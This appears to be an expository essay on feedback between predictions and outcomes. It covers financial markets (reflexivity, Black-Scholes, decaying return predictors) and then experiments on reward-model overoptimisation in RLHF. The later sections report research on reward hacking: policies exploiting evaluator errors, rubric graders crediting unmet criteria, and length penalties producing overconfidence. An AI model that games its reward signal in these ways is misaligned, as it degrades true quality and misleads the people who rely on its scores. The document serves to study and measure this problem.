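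These results concern a developer who tries to guess what the next test will contain, as companies do when they prepare for public leaderboards. Ordinary policy training involves no guessing, because the algorithm adjusts the policy only to scores it receives. If an evaluator never scores Swahili answers, keeping its tests private does nothing to make training improve those answers. To train the policy on Swahili, the developer has to add Swahili prompts and a way to score the answers.

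## Evidence from financial markets

Participants in the Kenyan experiment had only a week to react to each offer. Financial markets provide decades of data on what happens to prices after traders learn of a new formula or a new way to predict returns. A market price is also a prediction, and company directors, bank regulators and central banks act on it.

### Soros on reflexivity

The investor George Soros argues that prices help to create the conditions they seem to measure. *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from the claims that people never fully understand a situation they take part in (fallibility) and that they change it by acting on their imperfect views (reflexivity). Beliefs don't affect whether it is raining, but telling someone "I love you" may change how that person behaves, which may change the speaker's feelings and so whether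 the statement is true.

A share price can change a company's earnings in a similar way. Suppose a company has 100 shares and earns $100 a year, or $1 per share. It sells 100 new shares and invests the money at 5%. If the new shares sell for $10 each, earnings rise to $150, or $0.75 per share. If enthusiastic investors pay $30 each, earnings rise to $250, or $1.25 per share. The high price has raised the earnings per share that investors use to judge the price, at least for a while.

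Soros finds the same pattern in lending. Easy credit raises house prices, so fewer borrowers default, and banks relax their standards further because they treat house values as independent of how much they lend. In the 1970s, banks judged countries such as Brazil by the ratio of debt to national income or exports. New loans improved those ratios, which attracted more loans, until the United States raised interest rates and the lending boom collapsed.

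Economists already knew about feedback. For example, a high wheat price leads farmers to plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Soros calls feedback negative when it brings people's views and reality closer together, and he accepts that this kind is more common. But he claims that markets also produce positive feedback, in which a real trend and a misconception about it reinforce each other until the misconception becomes obvious and the trend reverses. On this view, an equilibrium with correct expectations is an extreme case. This is compatible with the 1954 theorems, which prove only that a correct public prediction exists.

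Soros also denies that anyone can assign probabilities to how participants' views will change, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. The convergence theorems for retraining assume that deploying the same model always has the same effect. If Soros is right, a response measured in one period may not hold in the next.

He says economists mostly ignored or dismissed the theory. Some critics told him it was obvious. He partly agrees, but replies that standard theory contradicts it by treating forecasting errors as random, when in practice many people make the same error at once. His complaint that economists neglected the subject is overstated. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) cites formal models going back to 1992 in which share prices influence decisions that change what firms are worth.

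Soros's theory is also hard to falsify. He describes the stages of a boom and bust but not when each begins, and he allows that negative feedback may stop the process at any time, so almost any price history fits. He offers his own trading profits as evidence, but they could reflect his skill as a trader rather than the merits of the theory. He concedes that the theory is pseudo-scientific by the philosopher Karl Popper's standards, though he says the same of efficient-market theory. *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* (2013), a sympathetic response, proposes mathematical models that leave room for Knightian uncertainty.

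### Option prices and the Black-Scholes formula

The history of option pricing offers more precise evidence. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, the strike price, up to a given date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value:

$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2)$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r+\sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

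Here $S$ is the share price, $K$ the strike price, $T$ the time left in years, $r$ the riskless interest rate, $\sigma$ the share's volatility and $N$ the cumulative normal distribution. The reasoning is that a trader can cancel an option's risk by holding the right number of shares against it and continuously adjusting that number. A position without risk should earn the riskless rate, and only one option price makes this true. At an interest rate of zero, a one-year option to buy a $100 share for $100 is worth about $8 if volatility is 20% a year and about $12 if it is 30%.

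Traders can look up every input to the formula except volatility, but they can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that an option's price implies. A share has only one volatility, so the most basic test of the formula is whether all options on the share that expire on the same date imply the same figure, whatever their strike prices.

Early option prices did not fit the Black-Scholes formula well. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2003) recounts in *An Equation and Its Worlds* that Black and Scholes found only an approximate fit in a New York broker's records. Prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, were at first even further from the formula. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences had become economically insignificant.

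Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, measured how well the Black-Scholes formula fit option prices without estimating volatility. For two options that differ only in strike price, his statistic is the smallest percentage error that the formula must make on at least one of them, whatever volatility is assumed. This error was about 2% for options on 30 companies between 1976 and 1978.

MacKenzie argues that the formula helped create this fit. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices to traders, who used them to find options that were expensive or cheap relative to others on the same share. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which moved the prices of both towards the formula's values.

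Market conditions also moved closer to the formula's assumptions. Black and Scholes had assumed that trading cost nothing, that anyone could borrow at the riskless rate, and that selling borrowed shares carried no penalty, none of which was close to true in 1973. Trading later became much cheaper, partly because of new technology. According to the exchange's lawyer, the formula contributed by making options look less like gambling. Regulators also let options dealers buy shares entirely with borrowed money if their holdings were close to the amounts calculated with the formula. In *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) conclude that the theory succeeded because of these changes and its use in trading, not because it described price patterns that already existed.

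Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, because cheaper trading makes it easier to remove pricing errors by any sound method. There was no comparable exchange where traders lacked the formula, so it is hard to tell how much. The mathematician Edward Thorp had used a nearly identical formula since 1967 to find overpriced options to sell, so at least one trader found it useful before it could have affected market prices.

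Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, worries that it may take too little evidence to say that a theory shapes its subject. Markets exist only because people act in certain ways, so in a weak sense people put every theory of markets into practice. At the other extreme is the claim that any formula would have come true if enough authoritative people had backed it. MacKenzie himself calls this claim crude, and hedging makes it implausible. If a popular formula had valued the $8 option above at $4, traders could have bought it, hedged it with shares, and made about $4 on average as long as the share's volatility really was 20%.

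### After the crash of 1987

MacKenzie (2006) reports in *An Engine, Not a Camera* that on 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 20%, and futures contracts on it fell by 29%. At a yearly volatility of 20%, a typical daily move is about 1.3%, so the index fell by about sixteen times that amount. The Black-Scholes option-pricing formula assumes that prices move smoothly and with constant volatility, and under those assumptions such a fall in one day is practically impossible.

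Rubinstein applied his statistic to options on this index from April 1986 to August 1992. The table compares options with strike prices about 9% below and 9% above the index, and gives the error on the median day.

| Year | Smallest error the formula must make on at least one option |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1989 | 7.7% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1991 | 13.1% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

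In 1986, options with low strike prices implied a volatility of about 18.5% and those with high strike prices about 17%. By 1992 the figures were 19% and 12.5%. Rubinstein hypothesizes that the 1987 crash made investors willing to pay more for protection against another one. But the error kept growing for years after the crash, so a single change of mind in 1987 can't be the whole explanation.

He also considered whether the formula was still right and the market was wrong. If so, traders could have made large profits by selling options with low strike prices and buying those with high ones. He did not test this, but thought such profits were unlikely to have remained available for years.

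Use of the theory may have contributed to the crash. Some investment funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy based on option theory that limits losses by selling as prices fall. The theory takes share price movements as given, but when many funds sell at once, they push prices down further. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* uses that term for cases where using a model undermines the model's assumptions. Portfolio insurance would fit that description, though how much of the fall these sales caused is disputed.

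Foss (2006), in *Pomo Periscope VI*, calls this label ad hoc. If a good fit shows that a theory shaped the market, and a bad fit shows that it shaped the market in reverse, no result could count against the idea. The objection to the labels is fair, but the explanations behind them can be tested. If traders' use of the formula brought prices into line with it, trading records should show them selling options priced above the formula's values. If portfolio insurance deepened the crash, the records should show heavy sales by insured funds after prices first fell.

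The economist Nicolas Brisset objects that the formula never became self-fulfilling, and cites the crash as proof. Rubinstein's figures support a narrower version of his objection, that traders who used the formula could bring option prices into line with one another but couldn't make share prices move as smoothly as it assumed. The low error in 1986 showed only that option prices were consistent with one another, and they could all have understated the risk of a crash.

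### Predictors that weakened after publication

Finance journals have published many variables that predict which shares will do better than others, such as a share's return over the past year. In their 2016 paper *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 of these predictors. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the shares it ranked highest and selling short those it ranked lowest. Compared with the period the original study covered, this return was on average 26% lower between the end of that period and the study's publication, and 58% lower after publication.

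Suppose a share costs $100 now and will be worth $110 in a year, a return of 10%. If investors believe a published prediction that such shares are cheap and bid the price up to $105, the return falls to 4.8%, which makes the prediction less accurate.

Another explanation is luck. Researchers who test many variables tend to publish those that did best in their data, and some of that success won't last. But the part due to luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has published the result. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% decline as an upper limit on the effect of luck, since traders who heard of the research early may have caused some of the decline. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publications.

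Other patterns in their data fit this account. Returns fell more for predictors that had originally earned more, and fell less among shares that are risky or expensive to trade. After publication, a predictor's returns also became more correlated with those of other published predictors, as expected if the same investors were using all of them. If the original returns had been only compensation for risk, there would be no obvious reason for publication to reduce them.

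Cheaper trading could also have reduced returns over the same decades, even if investors hadn't learned of the predictors from published research. *Anomalies across the Globe* (Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller, 2020) tested 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. That counts against both luck and a worldwide fall in trading costs as full explanations, since either should have weakened the predictors elsewhere too. But it also means that publication alone isn't enough to reduce returns. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading protected the returns in other countries.

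Replications differ on how many predictors worked in the first place. In *Replicating Anomalies* (2020), Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang gave very small companies less weight and found that 65% of 452 predictors failed an ordinary test of statistical significance. In *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (2022), Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann stayed closer to the original methods and reproduced 98% of the 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers. So most published results can be reproduced, but many may depend on companies too small for large investors to trade.

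Publication seems to have moved option prices towards the Black-Scholes formula and share returns away from the published predictions, although traders had the same motive in both cases. Buying an option priced below the formula's value raises its price towards that value. Buying a share that is underpriced according to a predictor also raises its price, which removes the predicted extra return.

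### A price that cannot guide the decision it reflects

Even a perfectly accurate price may be useless to someone who wants to act on it. Bond and colleagues consider a board that uses the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. Suppose a replacement would add 2 to the company's value, but directors find dismissals unpleasant and costly, so they want to act only if the company would be worth less than 5 under the current chief executive. (One estimate puts the directors' personal cost at 5.6% of the company's value, on average.) Traders know what the company would be worth without a replacement and foresee the board's decision, so the price equals the company's value after that decision.

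| Underlying value | Board's preferred decision | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Replace | 4 |
| 4 | Replace | 6 |
| 6 | Keep | 6 |
| 8 | Keep | 8 |

A price of 6 is correct in both middle rows, but the board can't tell from the price which row applies. The same is true of every price from 5 up to 7, because each fits two underlying values that are 2 apart.

If the board has no information besides the price, no set of prices works. If the underlying values 4 and 6 had the same price, the board would have to treat the two companies alike. Whether it replaced both chief executives, kept both or tossed a coin, one company would end up worth 2 more than the other, so their prices would differ. If instead every underlying value had its own price, the board could read the value from the price and make its preferred decision, which would give 4 and 6 the same price again. In practice, according to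 Bond and colleagues, trading might break down because dealers would lose money at any price they quoted.

The board can solve the problem with rough information of its own. Suppose its estimate of the underlying value is always off by less than 1. The estimate is then between 3 and 5 if the true value is 4, and between 5 and 7 if the true value is 6, so the ranges don't overlap. A board that sees a price of 6 and has an estimate of 4.7 therefore knows that the value is 4, even though the estimate alone wouldn't show whether the value was above or below 5. If errors could reach 1.5, an estimate of 5 would fit both values.

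In general, the largest possible error has to be less than half of what the intervention adds. Bond and colleagues distinguish three ranges of information quality for a company whose shareholders own what is left after it pays its debts.

- With precise information, the board always makes its preferred decision, and this is the only equilibrium.
- With moderately precise information, that equilibrium still exists, but there are others in which the board replaces too many chief executives. If it sometimes acts at values slightly above 5, it raises the prices of those companies, so that values less than 2 apart now share a price. Its own information can't always separate them, and so it goes on making the mistake. A board that watched the price of the company's debt instead could make the opposite mistake and act too rarely.
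- With imprecise information, the board can't follow its preferred rule. If an intervention always adds the same amount, there is no equilibrium at all.

Another remedy is to create a second price by letting traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the board replaces the chief executive. A share price of 6 would then indicate an underlying value of 4 if the contract price were near $1, or 6 if it were near zero.

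Bond and colleagues credit Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford with noticing a similar problem in 1997. If a central bank bases its policy on inflation forecasts, there may be no forecast consistent with the policy it causes. Suppose the bank wants 2% inflation and can offset any pressure it knows about. A correct forecast would then always be 2%, whether the economy was overheating or in a slump. But a forecast that never changes gives the bank no information about what to offset, so the bank can't choose the right policy and inflation won't be 2%.

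### How decisions affect what traders reveal

In the model of the board, the price contains everything that traders know. Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, instead assume that each trader knows a little and dislikes risk. The price then contains more of the traders' information when they trade on it more aggressively, and how aggressively they trade depends on how the government uses the price.

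Suppose a government helps weak banks and taxes strong ones. Traders are uncertain about a bank's underlying value, with a variance of 1, and the government has a private estimate whose error also has a variance of 1. If it offsets a quarter of any deviation from normal that its own estimate shows, a bank worth one point more than expected pays investors only 0.75 points more. But the variance of the payoff falls further, to

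$$0.75^2 \times 1 + 0.25^2 \times 1 = 0.625$$

Traders in this model buy in proportion to expected gain divided by variance, so they respond 1.2 times as strongly to their information (0.75/0.625). If the government based its help on the price alone, traders could work out the amount from the price, and the policy would no longer reduce their risk. They would trade less boldly, so the price would contain less information.

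The government therefore does better with moderate interventions of this kind if it commits to giving prices less weight than their accuracy seems to justify, much as Frankel and Kartik's lender does with credit data. Bond and Goldstein suggest that a policymaker who trusts private information too much could have the same effect. The opposite is true for policies that amplify differences, such as closing weak banks. When these policies depend on the government's private information, they add to traders' risk, so relying on prices instead makes prices more informative.

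Secrecy also has mixed effects. When the government is helping weak banks, publishing its estimates of the banks' value reduces traders' advantage and makes them trade less, while publishing its policy goals reduces traders' uncertainty and makes them trade more.

### Prices compared with scores

A market price comes from trades between people with money at stake, and a trader who finds a pricing error can usually profit only by trading in a way that reduces it. A reward model is fitted to labels, and a policy can gain by exploiting its errors without reducing them. Those errors remain until developers collect new labels. The decline of published return predictors is therefore no reason to expect that training a policy against an evaluator will correct the evaluator's errors.

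Market records also lack a direct measure of true value. Researchers can compare prices with one another or with later returns, whereas a developer can ask people to judge a policy's newest outputs. Those judgments matter because reward models trained on similar data, like the option prices of 1986, may agree closely with one another and all be wrong.

The board's problem applies more directly to a learned grader, because it comes from the decision rather than from how traders set prices. Suppose developers send every draft with a quality below 5 to an editor, who raises its quality by 2 points, and train a grader to predict the quality of the finished text. A draft of quality 4 and one of quality 6 should both score 6, so the developers can't use even a perfect grader's scores to decide which drafts to send. They could instead train it to predict the quality of the unedited draft, but people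 would then have to judge drafts before the editor changes them.

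## Experiments with an evaluator that stays fixed

Errors that look negligible when developers first test an evaluator can dominate once a policy trains against it. The ideal KL-penalised policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, apart from rescaling, so overrated outputs become more common. ($\beta$ is again the price of divergence.)

Suppose every output has a true quality of 0. The evaluator scores 999 in 1,000 of the starting policy's outputs correctly and gives the other a 5. Its average error on those outputs is 0.005, so it would look excellent when tested on them.

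| $\beta$ | Factor for overrated outputs | Their share of all outputs | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 148 | 13% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 96% | 4.8 |

If the overrated outputs start as a small share $p$ of all outputs, they reach half when $\beta$ is about $5/\ln(1/p)$. This threshold is 0.72 for one output in a thousand and 0.24 for one in a billion, so making the error a million times rarer lowers the threshold only by a factor of three. Actual training might never sample an output that rare, and then the policy could not learn to produce it.

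### The gold reward model

Measuring this effect in real training requires knowing the true quality of the policy's outputs at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, and treated its scores as true quality. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They then trained evaluators of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the evaluators, and tracked both the evaluators' scores and the gold model's.

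They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In best-of-$n$ sampling, an unchanged policy writes $n$ answers and the evaluator picks the one it scores highest. The resulting divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, and the gold score set to average zero at the start, the following curves fitted the results:

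$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $a'$ describe the early gains, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how quickly further optimisation erodes them. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = \exp(a'/b' - 1)$. The team chose the best-of-$n$ curve from results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope goes to infinity.

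One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidate answers, a small evaluator picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. With a hundred candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34.

Larger evaluators allowed the gold score to rise higher before it fell. In reinforcement learning, evaluator size mainly changed $b'$ and hardly affected $a'$. More data also helped, but evaluators of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

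Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty raised the evaluator's score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

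Random noise in the evaluator can't easily explain why the gold score falls. If the evaluator's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for high noise. The gold score then rises more slowly than the evaluator's score, but it doesn't fall. When the noise and the gold score have equal variance, for example, the gold score rises by half a point on average for each extra point of evaluator score. The team therefore attributes the fall mainly to errors that grow as outputs move away from the evaluator's training data.

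### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Researchers have since found the same pattern with other training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for rubric rewards on tasks outside the training distribution.

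Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on medical and scientific questions while GPT-4o-mini judged which rubric criteria each answer met. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked its verdicts but took no part in the training. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply, while the panel's levelled off. Of the criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous check, the share that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. A common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

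With a more accurate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. A more accurate fixed evaluator can therefore keep the error rate from growing, at least over a run of this length. With the weak grader, policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved similarly, which supports the earlier finding on policy size.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating optimisation as choosing the best of many answers whose qualities are normally distributed. The best of $N$ such answers is roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above average. A policy with a divergence of $K$ can do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and, in this model, carry no information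 about any others. The gain in true quality is therefore at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Allowing a divergence much larger than $\log(pM)$ gains nothing and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

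The tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest evaluator, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. $\log M$ itself explained 99.0%, which is too close to choose between the two from those data, although results from larger evaluators favoured the square root. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy, so they don't show whether the rule holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

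*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of evaluator for creative writing. One only judged which of two stories was better, and the other reasoned before judging. The reasoning evaluators agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only evaluator reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The two kinds of evaluator also differed in their training, so reasoning may not be the cause. Even among versions of a single reasoning evaluator, training with one that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training with one that had 82.3%.

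Two of their results are hard to reconcile with the 2022 findings. With reasoning evaluators, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, while two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. Larger policies may therefore exploit an evaluator sooner in some settings, although steps are not the same measure as divergence. Lower values of $\beta$, which weaken the penalty, also gave better policies across most of the range tested. In one set of runs, the peak gold rating rose from 357 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$, so if a weaker penalty eventually becomes harmful, it does so below that range.

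### Why low average error is not enough

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), Lukas Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that limiting a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. For example, the evaluator in the first table would still have an average error of only 0.01 before training if the outputs it scores at 5 had a true quality of −5 instead of 0. But at $\beta = 0.5$, average quality would fall from about 0 to −4.8.

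Errors among the highest-scoring outputs do most of the damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, assume that the starting outputs' qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the evaluator's scores are too, though perhaps in the wrong order. If $h(u)$ is the true quality of an output with score $u$, the ideal policy's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 h(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

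At $\beta = 0.1$, average quality is 0.900 with a perfect evaluator, 0.898 with one that ranks the worse half of the outputs in reverse order, and 0.595 with one that reverses the better half. When the better half is reversed, lowering $\beta$ first raises average quality from 0.5 to about 0.63, near $\beta = 0.2$, and then brings it back towards 0.5. This error alone produces a rise and fall like the one in the gold-model experiments.

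Zhang and colleagues applied the idea by having a model refine each rubric until it could distinguish between excellent answers. On health questions, this raised the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent from 22% to 34%. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had also written the rubrics.

A KL penalty may not limit the damage if some errors are extreme. Suppose one in a million of the starting policy's outputs is overrated by 1,000 points. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves the same gains 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Some policies then score arbitrarily high while barely diverging from the starting policy and without improving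 on its true quality.

They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself is light-tailed with no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. When they searched for text that one of them overrated, the best example was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 units of divergence for a gain of 0.03 points. Independence is less plausible, since a feature such as length can affect both quality and error. The falls in gold score suggest that at least one of the theorem's conditions fails in practice.

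These arguments take the evaluator's errors as given. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies how they arise in a neural network, in a case simple enough for proofs. Each output is a long list of normally distributed numbers, and its true reward depends on one hidden weighted sum of them. A two-layer network first learns to find that sum, then learns how reward depends on it. In both stages, each example counts in proportion to $\exp(\text{reward}/\text{temperature})$, so high-reward examples matter most. The temperature has the same role as $\beta$.

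The two stages need different temperatures. If the temperature is too low in the first stage, a few misleading high-reward examples can dominate before the network has found the right feature. A fixed minimum temperature prevents this, no matter how many numbers describe each output. In the second stage, a lower temperature pushes the policy toward higher rewards but magnifies the network's errors. If the reward has an ordinary rounded peak and nothing else changes, halving the temperature makes the part of the error bound due to limited data 2.6 times as large. Offsetting this takes about 45 times as many examples.

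The bound is worse when the weights come from an imperfect reward model instead of the observed rewards. These weights are largest for whatever the model rates most highly, including what it overrates by mistake. Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting of old comparisons may have a similar weakness. These figures are upper limits for an artificial problem, so they give little indication of the size of the effect in a language model.

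### Testing a corrected evaluator

When developers find a bias in an evaluator, such as a preference for long answers, they often subtract it from the score and then check the corrected evaluator on a fixed set of answers, called an audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can establish whether the correction worked. Training on the corrected score may improve true quality without affecting other biases, or improve it while changing another bias. It may also replace one bias with another without improving quality, or lower quality by removing something useful.

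Their proof constructs four starting policies, one for each outcome, and uses the same evaluator, correction, true reward and audit set for all of them. Every score computed on the audit set is therefore identical in the four cases, even if it uses the true reward.

The starting policy matters because its outputs determine which features change together. Suppose length and confidence are jointly normal in those outputs, the evaluator's score is linear in both, and $\beta = 1$. The correction subtracts one point for each standard deviation of length, so average length falls by one standard deviation. If length and confidence are uncorrelated, average confidence stays the same. If longer answers tend to hedge, with a correlation of −0.5, average confidence rises by half a standard deviation. In an audit set of answers from another source, the correlation between length and confidence is the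 same in both cases.

Lamparth and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in a 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained it against a published reward model with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and repeated each setup four times. Average response length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strong one, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while the share of open-ended trivia questions it answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

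They also retested a published method for removing length bias. Across all prompts together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the original. Best-of-$n$ sampling picks among answers to the same prompt, so the second result matters more for optimisation.

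The remedy is to optimise one policy against the original evaluator and another against the corrected one, then compare the true quality of their outputs and the other biases in them. These measurements are enough to distinguish the four outcomes. For practical use, the team recommends best-of-$n$ sampling or a short training run from at least two starting policies, with checks on correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included all the necessary evidence. Even the full procedure covers only the biases on the developer's list, and someone still has to judge the new outputs.

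### What a gold model can stand for

In a simulated experiment, the gold model can easily score the new outputs at every step. Because it also supplied the training labels, a gap between its scores and the evaluator's can't come from a change of raters or standards. If the gold score falls while the evaluator's rises, the evaluator has failed to reproduce the gold model's judgments. The experiments are therefore good evidence about errors due to limited data, limited capacity and distribution shift.

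These experiments leave out errors in the labels. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because human raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A policy that learns to impress such raters would lower true quality, but this would count as success in an experiment that treats the raters' verdict as the truth. Mahmoud and colleagues found a related problem with rubrics. Even when they trained the policy with the stronger grader, strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the starting model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

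A gold model is also a learned evaluator, and some inputs are unfamiliar to it too. For the riddle about holes and water, Gao and colleagues' gold model gave 0.55 to an answer about potholes in roads, more than it gave to "A sponge". *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies retraining, justifies using a 7-billion-parameter gold model on the grounds that it is much larger than the evaluators. The larger size makes the gold model harder to imitate, but doesn't make its judgments of strange outputs more like a person's.

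Gold models and evaluators from the same family may also share mistakes, in which case both scores rise together. The gold model in Raychev and colleagues' experiment was itself a verdict-only evaluator. It agreed with Reddit voters on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on stories from an optimised policy. In one configuration, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only policy at its peak began with the same line. When a different model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it was almost evenly split, preferring those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases.

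People could settle such disagreements without scoring every output. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) suggests comparing answers from different stages of training. For example, people could compare answers from when the gold score peaked with answers from the end of the run, to test whether they also find the later answers worse.

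## Experiments with an evaluator retrained on the policy's outputs

Developers can use people's judgments of a policy's newest answers both to measure the evaluator's errors and to retrain it. In each round of iterated RLHF, raters compare pairs of answers from the latest policy, and developers fit a new reward model to these comparisons, either alone or combined with those from earlier rounds. They then train a policy against the new reward model, and this policy generates the answers for the next round.

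Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this procedure in 2022 to train an early chatbot. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi write in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that Bai's team had found its reward models poorly calibrated among high-scoring answers, for which it had few comparisons. A better policy writes more high-scoring answers, so each round supplied some of the missing comparisons.

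### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds, using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of raters. The policy had 410 million parameters and the evaluators had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The team then trained the policy for 6,000 steps and regularly scored its answers to 2,000 new prompts with both the evaluator and the gold model. They repeated almost every set-up with eight random seeds. The KL penalty was so weak ($\beta = 0.0001$) that one point of reward offset the penalty for up to 10,000 units of divergence, so it did little to stop the policy from exploiting the evaluator's errors.

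In the first round, the gold score rose and then collapsed, falling below zero at a divergence of about 200. When the team pooled the data from all rounds and restarted the policy each time, the gap between the evaluator's average score and the gold model's narrowed each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth round with every method.

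The team compared three sets of training data for the evaluator: the newest 1,000 comparisons, all comparisons so far (4,000 by the fourth round), and a mixed sample the size of one round. Training on all comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. The mixed sample did slightly better than the newest data alone.

The evaluator trained only on the newest comparisons had no more data in round four than in round one, yet it avoided the collapse, so labels on recent outputs help even when their number stays the same. The advantage of pooling probably comes mostly from the amount of data, since the mixed sample also covered every round but did worse. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 could help a lot. No run used 4,000 comparisons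 from the original policy, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from fresh outputs.

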